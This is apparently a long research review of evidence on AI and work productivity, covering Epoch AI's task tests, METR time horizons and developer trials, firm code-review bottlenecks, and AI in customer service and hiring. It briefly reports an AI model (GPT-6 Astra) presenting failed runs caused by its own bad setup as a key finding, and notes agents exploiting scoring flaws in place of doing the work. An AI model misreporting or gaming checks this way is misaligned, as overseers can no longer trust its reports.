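In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other AI models in a pilot experiment, a small trial that tests whether a larger study is worth doing. These models use tokens both to reason and to answer, and Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. A researcher would normally raise the limit and repeat those runs, but Astra reported the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do.

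Suppose one of those models gets 60% of the questions right when it has enough tokens. If 22% of its runs end early and count as wrong, its score falls to about 47%. A model that reasons longer would lose even more, so the experiment could also rank the models in the wrong order. The main conclusion would then be false, even if the code, tables and text were all fine.

In another task, Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic and received many examples of Epoch AI's style. It put so much information into the chart that readers would have struggled to find the point. Epoch AI's designer made a simple, clean chart for the same assignment. None of the examples included an explicit rule such as "leave out whatever the reader doesn't need", and Fable evidently did not infer it.

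Epoch AI now partly automates the making of basic charts and has removed this step from the test, because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. That success rate was good enough because the charts are easy to check. A basic chart has a clear specification, and a person can see within a minute whether the axes and data are right. If the chart is wrong, another attempt takes little effort.

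None of the six models in Hong's November test met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. If the tasks and grading were the same as in October, Anthropic's best score rose from 65% to 82% within weeks, while OpenAI's did not change.

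In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. A critic agent that runs on the same model as the worker may therefore miss the same problems, as Claudius's AI CEO did.

OpenAI was much more confident when it announced GPT-6.2, promising "professional outputs that match industry standards" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The two claims may both be true of different work, since a document can look professional and still rest on a bad experiment.

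The finding that no model met the standard on any task is easy to overinterpret. Epoch AI removes tasks once a model can do them, so the test will tend to consist of unsolved tasks however good the models become. The test also covers only one research institute, which has its own style and unusually high standards for evidence, so an office that mostly sends routine letters could get very different results.

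### What a 65% score is worth

An average score of 65% can describe very different results. Suppose a model writes 20 reports, each graded on 20 criteria. The average is 65% if every report meets 13 criteria, which leaves none ready to use, but it is also 65% if 13 reports are perfect and the other seven meet none. Hong and colleagues found something closer to the first case. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of the results if an employee had submitted it.

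The criteria also differ in importance, so a model that earns 65% of the points hasn't necessarily done 65% of the work. A missing source and an invalid experiment may each lose one point, but an editor can add the source in five minutes, whereas the experiment has to be redone. Hong and colleagues suspect that models earn many of their points on the easier criteria. They note, for example, that the models propose promising research directions but are much worse at turning them into feasible experiments.

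An unacceptable AI draft can still save time. If a report takes ten hours to write by hand, and an employee spends two hours checking the AI's draft and three correcting it, the employee saves five hours. If the draft rests on a bad experiment, correcting it may take nine hours instead of three, and the employee would have finished an hour sooner without AI. With these numbers, using the AI saves time on average if more than one draft in six can be corrected in three hours.

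This works only if the employee finds the fault. Astra presented its missing answers as a discovery, so a hurried reader might have been impressed. Checking also becomes a burden when agents produce a lot. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even non-technical staff there would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Many of them instead build tools to monitor the agents, so some of the output goes unread.

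Hong and colleagues expect a large economic effect as models reach the full standard on more tasks, because people can then stop correcting them. This is probably partly right, since a report that needs no check saves all ten hours instead of five. But the accountants who finished their monthly close a week earlier were using AI that made mistakes, and Epoch AI handed over its basic charts before Fable 5.1 got them right every time. Savings can grow gradually well before a model reaches 100%, if its work is quick to check and its mistakes are easy to correct.

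Early signs suggest that some clients hire freelancers to fix unfinished AI work. *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026) cites a Guardian report that listings for people to clean up AI output have risen by 87%. Freelancers complain that clients offer too little for this work, perhaps because a client who already has a draft assumes that most of the job is done. In the case of GPT-5.5's bathroom, though, a designer would have had to rebuild the 3D model from the beginning.

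OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand for freelance services is shifting as more people use AI. Projects that involve AI have larger budgets and more hours of work, and clients combine tasks in new ways. Both companies benefit if people believe that AI creates work for freelancers, and the projects may be larger because large clients were the first to ask for AI. Still, clients would have little reason to pay for the extra hours if agents could already finish the projects alone.

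## Software development with AI tools

Developers can often test programs automatically, whereas checking a bathroom design may require a client to open a 3D model. Coding agents run such tests themselves, read the error messages and try again. AI companies also use automatic checks in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. This training has driven gains in coding and mathematics, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

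Software is unusually easy to study. Development tools record who wrote each piece of code, who checked it and when it reached customers, so researchers can compare the amount of code people write with the amount of software firms finish. Since AI agents arrived, the amount of code has risen much faster than the amount of finished software.

### How METR measures a time horizon

In March 2025 METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models, introduced a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability. Task length means the time a skilled person needs. When an AI agent succeeds, it is usually several times faster than that person.

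METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it tests AI agents on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. It relies on estimates for the rest. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR's staff look for runs in which it exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.

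Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only 1 hour 10 minutes. These two numbers imply that k is about 0.6. On the same curve, the model would complete about 40% of 24-hour tasks and 95% of five-minute ones.

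A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a firm can hand over 12-hour jobs without checking the results. A developer who can't easily tell which attempts failed will care more about the 80% horizon, or an even stricter one. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

A 50% success rate can also combine tasks that a model always completes with tasks that it always fails. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A developer who knew which tasks it reliably completed could delegate those with confidence.

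The people METR hires have never worked on the code before, so a "12-hour task" may take a developer who already knows the project much less than 12 hours.

### Why longer horizons are harder to measure

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calculates that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best model would have a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached half that within weeks, but the 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and had often guessed how long people would take to do them. In May, METR warned that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable.

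Time-horizon estimates seem fairly stable when there are enough tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and the new estimates were generally within the old margins of error. But when a model solves almost every task, there are too few failures to estimate its limit.

Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. If three professionals each spend 40 hours on a task at $100 an hour, timing that task costs $12,000, and timing a hundred such tasks costs $1.2 million. A newer model may also come out before the professionals finish.

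Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at judgement than at coding. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful. The models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did, Newsroom America reports.

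Time horizons are hard to measure for tasks that depend on judgement, such as coming up with a research idea. A computer can't score the idea, so people have to, and they may disagree or find out only months later whether it was good. The length of the task is also uncertain, since one researcher may have a good idea in an afternoon and another may need a year.

Automatic tests miss some of what matters even in ordinary coding. METR's *Notes* summarise a March 2026 study of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. It found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the benchmark's tests. At that rate, an agent that passes the tests on 80% of tasks produces acceptable code on only about 40%.

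*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons on benchmarks with those on real work inside AI companies. Forecasters have used Epoch AI's index of benchmark results to extend METR's chart to newer models. At 80% success, these estimates are 33 times the horizon OpenAI found on its own work and 41 times Google's. A model with an estimated horizon of 33 hours would therefore have a horizon of about one hour on OpenAI's work. Naam adds that the gap is growing.

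This objection is strong against forecasts that treat METR's chart as a measure of real jobs, but weaker against the chart itself, because METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and expects time horizons to differ enormously between fields.

### Slower with AI, but convinced of the opposite

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial for METR to study how much AI helps a developer who stays in charge, which time horizons don't measure. The trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, used tools from February to June 2025.

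Earlier experiments had mostly found that AI saves time. In one, developers using AI wrote a basic web server 56% faster, but the task was unusually simple, and the model's training data probably included many similar servers. Studies of real work had found increases of 14–51% in lines of code, commits or pull requests. A commit is a saved set of changes to the code, and a pull request is a larger submission for colleagues to check and add to the product. All of these counts can rise without a gain in productivity, for example if AI writes ten lines where five would do, or if a developer splits one pull request into two.

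Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the tasks in advance. They recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on corrections that colleagues asked for.

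Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning specialists 38%.

The setting favoured the developers over the AI tools. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had very high standards. Only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and unclear or no evidence for the other ten. They warned against applying the result to other developers or later models.

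The models tested are now far out of date, so the 19% slowdown does not measure the effect of current models. The developers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant, because many claims about AI and productivity rest on people's estimates of the time they saved.

### Why the follow-up probably understates the gain

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second METR trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects worked on more than 800 tasks.

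| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both groups' intervals in the second trial include zero, so neither result alone proves that AI saved time. The estimate for returning developers changed by 37 percentage points in less than a year, but it comes from only ten people.

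METR (2026) thinks the true gain was probably larger than the trial measured. Participants had to do about half of their tasks without AI, and a growing share of developers refused. Those who expected the most from AI were the most likely to stay out. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline.

Developers who did join could keep tasks out of the trial. In a survey, 30–50% said they had withheld some because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it.

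Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours without AI. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to one hour each. This reduces the total from 40 hours to 31, or 22.5%. If the developer withholds two of those three tasks from a trial, the measured reduction is from 32 hours to 29, or about 9%. If the developer withholds all three, the measured effect is zero. Random assignment can't correct this, because the developer removes the tasks before assignment.

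Tasks can also drop out of the comparison after they have been randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon the slowest tasks, the remaining times make work without AI look faster than it is. Task times were also hard to measure because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

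METR believes AI probably saved developers more time in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers the trial very weak evidence of how much more. Wider use of AI will make such experiments even harder.

### Two models instead of AI or no AI

METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, gave every participant AI, randomly assigning them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time for the same task, which was to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model).

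People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, making them about 1.8 times as fast. Participants could not withhold tasks that suited AI, and none were required to work without it.

The 1.8 figure compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either improves on working without AI. The task also suits AI, because an agent can try a change, time the script and keep whatever makes it faster. Most developers also have to find out what customers want and convince colleagues that a change is safe, and a better model may help less with that work. The pilot does suggest that results from one generation of models go out of date quickly, since Fable 5 was in use by July, five months after the release of Opus 4.6.

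### From code to finished software at 718 firms

A faster developer raises a firm's output only if the rest of the firm can turn the extra code into working software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed this process at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026.

Chen and Stratton use data from Jellyfish, a company whose software helps firms track the work of their engineering teams. The data cover 700,000 workers and about 300 million events, including code changes, code reviews, task updates and calendar entries. They also show when each firm began to use AI tools such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Chen and Stratton distinguish agents from AI assistants, which only suggest code while a developer works.

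Some studies estimate the effects of AI with difference-in-differences. Suppose an adopter goes from 100 completed tasks a month to 108, while similar firms without AI go from 100 to 105. The estimated effect of AI is then 3%, because the adopter would probably have gained the other 5% anyway.

Chen and Stratton defend the parallel-trends assumption by pointing out that firms take very different amounts of time over legal checks, security approval and small trials, for reasons that probably have little to do with how fast they are growing. The assumption would fail if firms tended to buy agents just before a busy period, because the estimate would include growth that would have happened without AI. The estimate could be too low if firms bought agents when a project was in trouble.

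| Measure | Effect of AI assistants | Effect of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Completed tasks and projects | Small, not significant | Small, not significant |

Chen and Stratton measure output with Jira, a program that teams use to organise their work. They count the tasks that a firm completes and larger projects, such as a whole new feature. A task is complete only when its code is in use. Both counts rose slightly with agents, but the increases could be due to chance.

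The data are compatible with agents having raised output by up to 12%, but not by more, so the result doesn't prove that they had no effect. A 12% increase would be 40% as large as the increase in lines of code and about half as large as the increase in pull requests.

A simple count of tasks would miss some of the growth in output if firms used agents to take on bigger tasks. Chen and Stratton checked this by predicting how long each task would take an engineer, and the average predicted time didn't change. Partial use of agents within firms can't explain the gap between the gains in code and output, because it would dilute both.

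Chen and Stratton also found no significant effect on employment. For agents, they rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total workforce. The estimate for engineers is less precise and is compatible with a loss of one engineering job in ten.

### How code review becomes a bottleneck

Before new code goes into a product, another engineer normally reads it, asks for changes and approves it. Agents added to this work. After firms adopted them, reviewers received more submissions, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision.

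Suppose a team has 1,000 hours a week for writing code and 300 hours for reviewing it. Without AI, a pull request takes ten hours to write and 2.5 hours to review. The team can write 100 a week and review up to 120, so it finishes all 100. With AI agents, it can write 123 a week, an increase of 23%, but each review takes 10% longer.

| Situation | Pull requests written per week | Most the team can review | Finished |
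|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 100 | 120 | 100 |
| With agents, reviews take as long as before | 123 | 120 | 120 |
| With agents, reviews take 10% longer | 123 | 109 | 109 |
| Longer reviews, but writing is twice as fast as before agents | 200 | 109 | 109 |
| Longer reviews, with 30 hours moved from writing to review | 119 | 120 | 119 |

With longer reviews, output rises by only 9%, although pull requests increase by 23%. The backlog grows by 14 pull requests a week and reaches 140 after ten weeks, more than the reviewers can check in a week. A better coding agent would only make the backlog grow faster.

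Moving 30 hours, just 3% of the writing time, from writing to review solves most of the problem in this example. If it were that easy in practice, more firms would presumably have done it by March 2026. Reviewers have to understand the existing code, and a firm may have few people who do. A less experienced reviewer could approve more pull requests by reading them less carefully, as the junior accountants did with the AI's uncertain answers. This would raise the number of finished tasks, but customers would find the bugs that the reviewer missed.

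### More apps, but no more downloads

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar pattern with much larger numbers. MIT Sloan's September 2026 article *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180% in total, but the developers started only 50% more projects and released 30% more software than developers who did not use AI.

About a sixth of the percentage gain in coding activity carried through to releases. The researchers attribute the loss to later steps done by people, which AI speeds up less than writing code. They expect better AI to relieve these bottlenecks eventually.

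Demirer and colleagues' 180% estimate is six times Chen and Stratton's estimate for lines of code, probably partly because Demirer and colleagues studied developers who used AI, while Chen and Stratton averaged over everyone at firms that adopted it. The two studies also measure different outcomes, so the 30% rise in releases doesn't contradict the 12% limit on completed tasks.

The number of software releases may be a poor measure of useful output. Developers who adopted AI put more apps in the popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match. Some of the new apps may serve small groups well, and others may need time to find an audience. But an app that nobody downloads or pays for adds almost nothing to the measured productivity of the information sector.

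### Have firms adapted since March 2026?

Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026, a month after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and before Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra. Many firms had only just started using agents by then. An optimist can reasonably argue that firms have since reorganised and now use agents to review code as well as write it. Factories also needed time to rearrange their machines when they switched from steam to electricity.

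The next available data give this argument little support. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, cites records that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. By May, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. These records have no comparison group as good as Chen and Stratton's, and May is only two months after March. Still, they suggest that the review problem was getting worse while firms had good reason to fix it.

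Evidence from Anthropic is more favourable. In the second quarter of 2026, its staff added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output, though others at METR disagree.

In a simple economic model, producing eight times as much code could double research output. Suppose coding takes a third of a researcher's time, and output is proportional to (amount of code)^(1/3) × (amount of other work)^(2/3). If code grows eightfold and other work stays the same, output doubles, because the cube root of 8 is 2.

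Kwa assumes that each line of code is as useful and concise as before, which is doubtful given what happened to reviews at the 718 firms. If half of the new code were padding, useful code would grow only fourfold, and output in this model would rise by 59% instead of doubling.

METR has also tried to measure the end result of an AI company's work, which is the progress of its models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. If so, AI alone raised the pace by at least half on the central estimate. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

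Outsiders can't check much of the evidence on whether AI has sped up Anthropic's research and development. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

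If the central estimate is right, agents have raised final output at Anthropic far more than Chen and Stratton's 12% limit for ordinary firms. Newer models may be part of the reason, since the assessment is from October. Anthropic is also unusual because it makes the agents, can use them before anyone else, and employs many people who know how to use them well. Even there, pass-through seems incomplete, because eight times as much code has accompanied only about twice the progress.

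## Customer service and job interviews

At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, much of the extra code from AI agents was held up at later steps such as review. Customer service work usually ends when the customer has an answer or a refund, so time saved in a chat is more likely to become extra output. Researchers have measured AI in such conversations both as an aid to workers and as a replacement for them.

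### An assistant that spread good habits

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied one of the first large workplace tests of generative AI, which began in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. It followed 5,172 support workers at a large company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small US firms in chats that lasted about 40 minutes. An AI assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 suggested replies, which workers could use, edit or ignore, and linked to technical documents.

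Each worker needed a three-hour training session before using the assistant, and only two people could teach it, so members of the same team started in different months. In total, 1,636 workers got the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare workers who had it with those who did not have it yet.

The assistant raised the number of problems a worker solved per hour by 15%, from about 2 to 2.3. The estimate would have been 24% without adjusting for differences between workers, because those who got the assistant were already faster. Chats became 8.5% shorter, and workers handled more of them at once. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved barely changed.

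If customers have the same number of problems as before, a 15% productivity gain means the company needs about 13% fewer working hours. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on whether the company cut jobs.

The least skilled fifth of workers solved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth had no significant gain and did slightly worse on quality. The earlier working paper, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), reported gains of 14% on average and 34% for novices and low-skilled workers. New workers with the assistant reached 2.5 solved problems per hour after two months, compared with eight to ten months for those without it.

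The developer had trained the assistant on past chats labelled with their outcomes, giving extra weight to those of the best workers. A good support worker, for example, asks more questions before offering a solution, which takes longer at first but avoids solving the wrong problem. A rule for when to do this is hard to write, but a model can learn it from examples and suggest the right question to a beginner. With the assistant, low-skilled workers began to write more like high-skilled ones.

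During software outages, when the assistant was unavailable, workers who had used it were still faster than before they got it, and the longer they had used it, the faster they were. This was true only of those who had followed its suggestions closely. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that workers learned from the assistant as well as copying its replies.

The tool repeated the best workers' habits, so they had little to learn from it. They still followed its suggestions more and more often, which could eventually leave the developer with fewer good original answers for training.

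### Better ratings, but the same problems

A randomised trial at Alibaba found a similar pattern with a newer model. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,940 support workers at Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, all with less than a year in the job. Customers there first talk to a chatbot, which looks up their orders and offers a fixed set of solutions. If that fails, they can talk to a person. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of the workers had an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat.

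The workers used the assistant's drafts in only about a fifth of their chats. Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify a problem by 8% (three seconds) and the length of the whole chat by 1% (six seconds). The share of rated chats that received one or two stars out of five fell by 1.2 percentage points, from about 35%. But customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days, and on average 38% did.

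Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant did not change what workers could offer. If a refund needs the seller's approval, a worker who diagnoses the problem faster still can't grant it without that approval, though the customer may give a better rating for a quick and polite reply.

Ratings rose by 0.8 points among the workers with the lowest ratings before the trial, and fell by almost 0.3 points among the best fifth. The best workers' customers also came back slightly more often. Ni and colleagues suspect the assistant disrupted these workers' routines. Taobao workers handle two or three chats at once, and the best ones spent longer away from each customer when they used the assistant. Even so, the fall in ratings is surprisingly large, since these workers used the assistant in only 18% of their chats.

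Ni and colleagues advise against giving such a tool to everyone in the same way. Alibaba extended the tool to all its support workers the day after the trial ended.

### Klarna replaces people, then hires again

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, had AI answer customers directly. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* gives the company's figures from February 2024. The assistant, which ran on OpenAI's technology, had 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff, satisfied customers as well as human agents did and reduced repeat inquiries by 25%. Customers finished in under two minutes, compared with 11 before. According to Fortune (2024), Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its 2024 profit.

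The figure of 700 depends heavily on how long a person would have needed for each conversation. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would take about 420,000 hours, a month's work for some 2,600 people. At two minutes each, they would take about 480 people a month. Klarna's figure lies between the two, perhaps because support staff handle several chats at once and the 11 minutes included waiting.

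Comparing two minutes with 11 is also unfair if the assistant gets the easier questions. Suppose two-thirds of chats take a person six minutes and the rest take 21, for an average of 11. If the assistant takes over all the short chats, its two minutes should be compared with six. The staff's average then rises to 21 minutes, although nobody has become slower.

Klarna laid off workers and paused hiring in 2024, but later decided it had gone too far. Perspective AI's *Klarna AI Customer Service* (2026), a software vendor's case study, reports that chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski admitted this to Bloomberg in May 2025 and reopened hiring for premium support. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* describes the plan as AI for easy questions and people for VIP service. Klarna has tried recruiting some of its own customers to log in and provide this service when needed.

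Customer Experience Dive reports that in November 2025 Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million. In early 2026, Klarna was still giving a figure of just over 850 staff.

Klarna's return to human staff suggests that its original plan underestimated how often customers need or want a person. It does not mean that Klarna abandoned the assistant or that the assistant had failed at simple questions. The rise from 700 to 853 could reflect growth in Klarna's business rather than a better assistant. All these figures come from Klarna, which was preparing to go public when it introduced the assistant and had good reason to present it as a success.

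### Why a closed case may not be solved

Klarna's two-thirds figure is the share of chats that the assistant handled, not the share of problems it solved. A chat can end because the customer got a refund or gave up. If a firm counts every chat that ends without a transfer to a person as resolved, it can raise its resolution rate by making the transfer button harder to find.

Suppose a chatbot closes 70 of 100 cases by itself. If its customers returned as often as customers served by Taobao's human staff, about 27 of the 70 would come back within three days. The firm could report a 70% resolution rate, although at most about 43 cases had stayed closed.

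Repeat contacts are a better measure, but they can understate or overstate the number of unresolved problems. Some customers give up and shop elsewhere without contacting support again, and others may return just to ask when a refund already on its way will arrive. Customer ratings are even less complete. Customers rated only about 15% of the chats in the Alibaba trial, and the ratings improved without any fall in repeat contacts. The most direct way to check a refund is to confirm that the customer received the right amount.

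### Simulated customers

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark in which one language model plays a customer and another plays the support agent. The customer has an identity and a goal, such as moving to an earlier flight, and the agent has company rules and tools for looking up and changing records. After the conversation, software compares the company's database with the correct final state, so an agent that promises a refund but never issues it fails.

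The benchmark's online shop has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, according to *CAST* (2026). Its 115 tasks include cancellations, returns, exchanges and address changes. Seven of the agent's 15 tools can change the database, so the agent has many chances to do something it should not.

In 2024, leading models such as GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half the tasks. They completed fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks correctly in all eight attempts. These results are dated, since GPT-4o is several generations behind GPT-6 Astra, but a support desk still needs an agent that gets the same task right every time.

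A later version, τ²-bench, adds technical support for mobile phones. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that the customer also has tools in these tasks. The agent can't change a setting on the customer's phone, so it has to explain what to do and work out from the reply whether the customer did it. An agent can find the right solution and still fail because its instructions are confusing.

High scores on these tests should be read with some caution. *J-tau* (2026), which introduces a Japanese version of the benchmark, finds that the original still contains tasks with no solution or more than one correct outcome, despite several revisions. It also finds that the way the original combines scores overestimates some models. The airline part has only 50 tasks, so two faulty ones could change a model's score there by four percentage points.

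The database check can also miss false statements to customers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists incorrect information among the typical failures in customer service, along with broken rules and unfinished transactions. If an agent wrongly tells a customer that a warranty has expired, the database may still be correct.

### Job interviews by a voice agent

Support work also provides the best evidence on AI interviews. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran a trial with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large US and European companies. Between March and June 2025, the firm randomly assigned 67,056 applications: 40,103 to an AI voice agent, 13,557 to a human recruiter, and the rest to a choice between the two.

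The voice agent turned the applicant's speech into text, used a language model to write the next question and read it aloud. It followed the recruiters' interview guide, which covered up to 14 topics, and could ask follow-up questions. Unlike Luna at Andon Market, it always disclosed that it was an AI and did not decide whom to hire. A human recruiter reviewed every interview, along with a language and reasoning test, and made the decision.

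| Share of all applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | +17% |

For every 1,000 applications, the AI interviews led to about ten more people starting work and eight more still employed a month later. In both groups, about 82% of those who started were still employed after a month, so the second increase came entirely from more people starting.

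The AI interviews covered a median of nine topics, compared with five for human recruiters, partly because recruiters more often ended an interview early when an applicant was clearly unsuitable. Jabarian and Henkel argue that the AI's more consistent questions gave recruiters better information. Recruiters may instead have been more lenient with interviews they had not conducted, since they gave them slightly higher scores. But if they had only lowered their standards, the extra recruits should have done worse, and the 2026 version of the study finds no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

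The recruiters had not expected this, as 61% of those surveyed had predicted lower-quality interviews. About 5% of interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% because the system failed. In a survey that only 14% of invited applicants completed, people found the AI less natural but were as willing to recommend the firm. After the study was complete, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG, which had no role in the analysis.

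Among successful remote applicants, AI interviews took place after a median of 0.32 days, compared with 0.51 for human interviews. But the decision took 6.7 days instead of 2.6, and the time from application to first day was 22 days instead of 19. Recruiters were slower to review interviews they had not conducted, so the delay moved to the next step, as it did with code review.

Of the applicants who could choose, 78% picked the AI, perhaps because it was available at any hour. Those who did had lower test scores on average than those who picked a person. A follow-up study, described in Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, finds that offering the choice benefits firms and highly skilled applicants but disadvantages less experienced ones.

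### What makes a conversation easy to hand over

Most of these conversations are short. The AI interviews lasted a median of under ten minutes, and the Taobao chats averaged about eight minutes. A mistake in one conversation usually doesn't affect later ones, because each involves a new customer or applicant, whereas an error in a company's books carries over into the following month.

Clear rules help too, because the firm can write down which questions to ask and which refunds to allow. But if the rules don't permit the solution a customer needs, an AI agent that follows them perfectly will close the case without solving the problem.

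A firm has to set up and test an AI interviewer before using it, so the savings depend on how many interviews it conducts. Jabarian and Henkel assume a fixed cost of $10,000. At their lowest AI price, $1.30 per interview, the system pays for itself after 8,475 interviews if a human interview costs $2.48, as in the Philippines. If a human interview costs $6.37, as it might in a high-wage country, it takes 1,972. At their highest AI price, $3.03, the system never pays for itself in the Philippines. These estimates leave out the gains from better hires and the losses from slower decisions. A small firm that interviews 50 people a year would need decades to recover the set-up cost, so it would have to buy a ready-made service.

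Large volumes also provide training examples. The assistant in the 2020 study made no suggestion when it had too little data on a topic. It helped most with moderately rare problems, where it cut chat times by 14%, compared with about 10% for the most common ones, which workers already knew how to solve. But a firm that wants to replace people would start with the common problems, because AI can handle those without help.

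The remaining cases need a person, and the system has to recognise them. PSG avoided this problem by sending every interview to a recruiter, which made the wait longer. A chatbot that passes on only some cases saves more labour, but it can miss a hard case that looks easy. Letting customers ask for a person at any time would catch some of these mistakes, but not the ones they don't notice. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that Jabarian considers today's voice AI best suited to high-volume, structured roles.

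When AI handles the easy conversations, the work left for people is harder, and new support workers have fewer simple cases to learn from, as junior accountants do.

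## What firms and workers report about AI use

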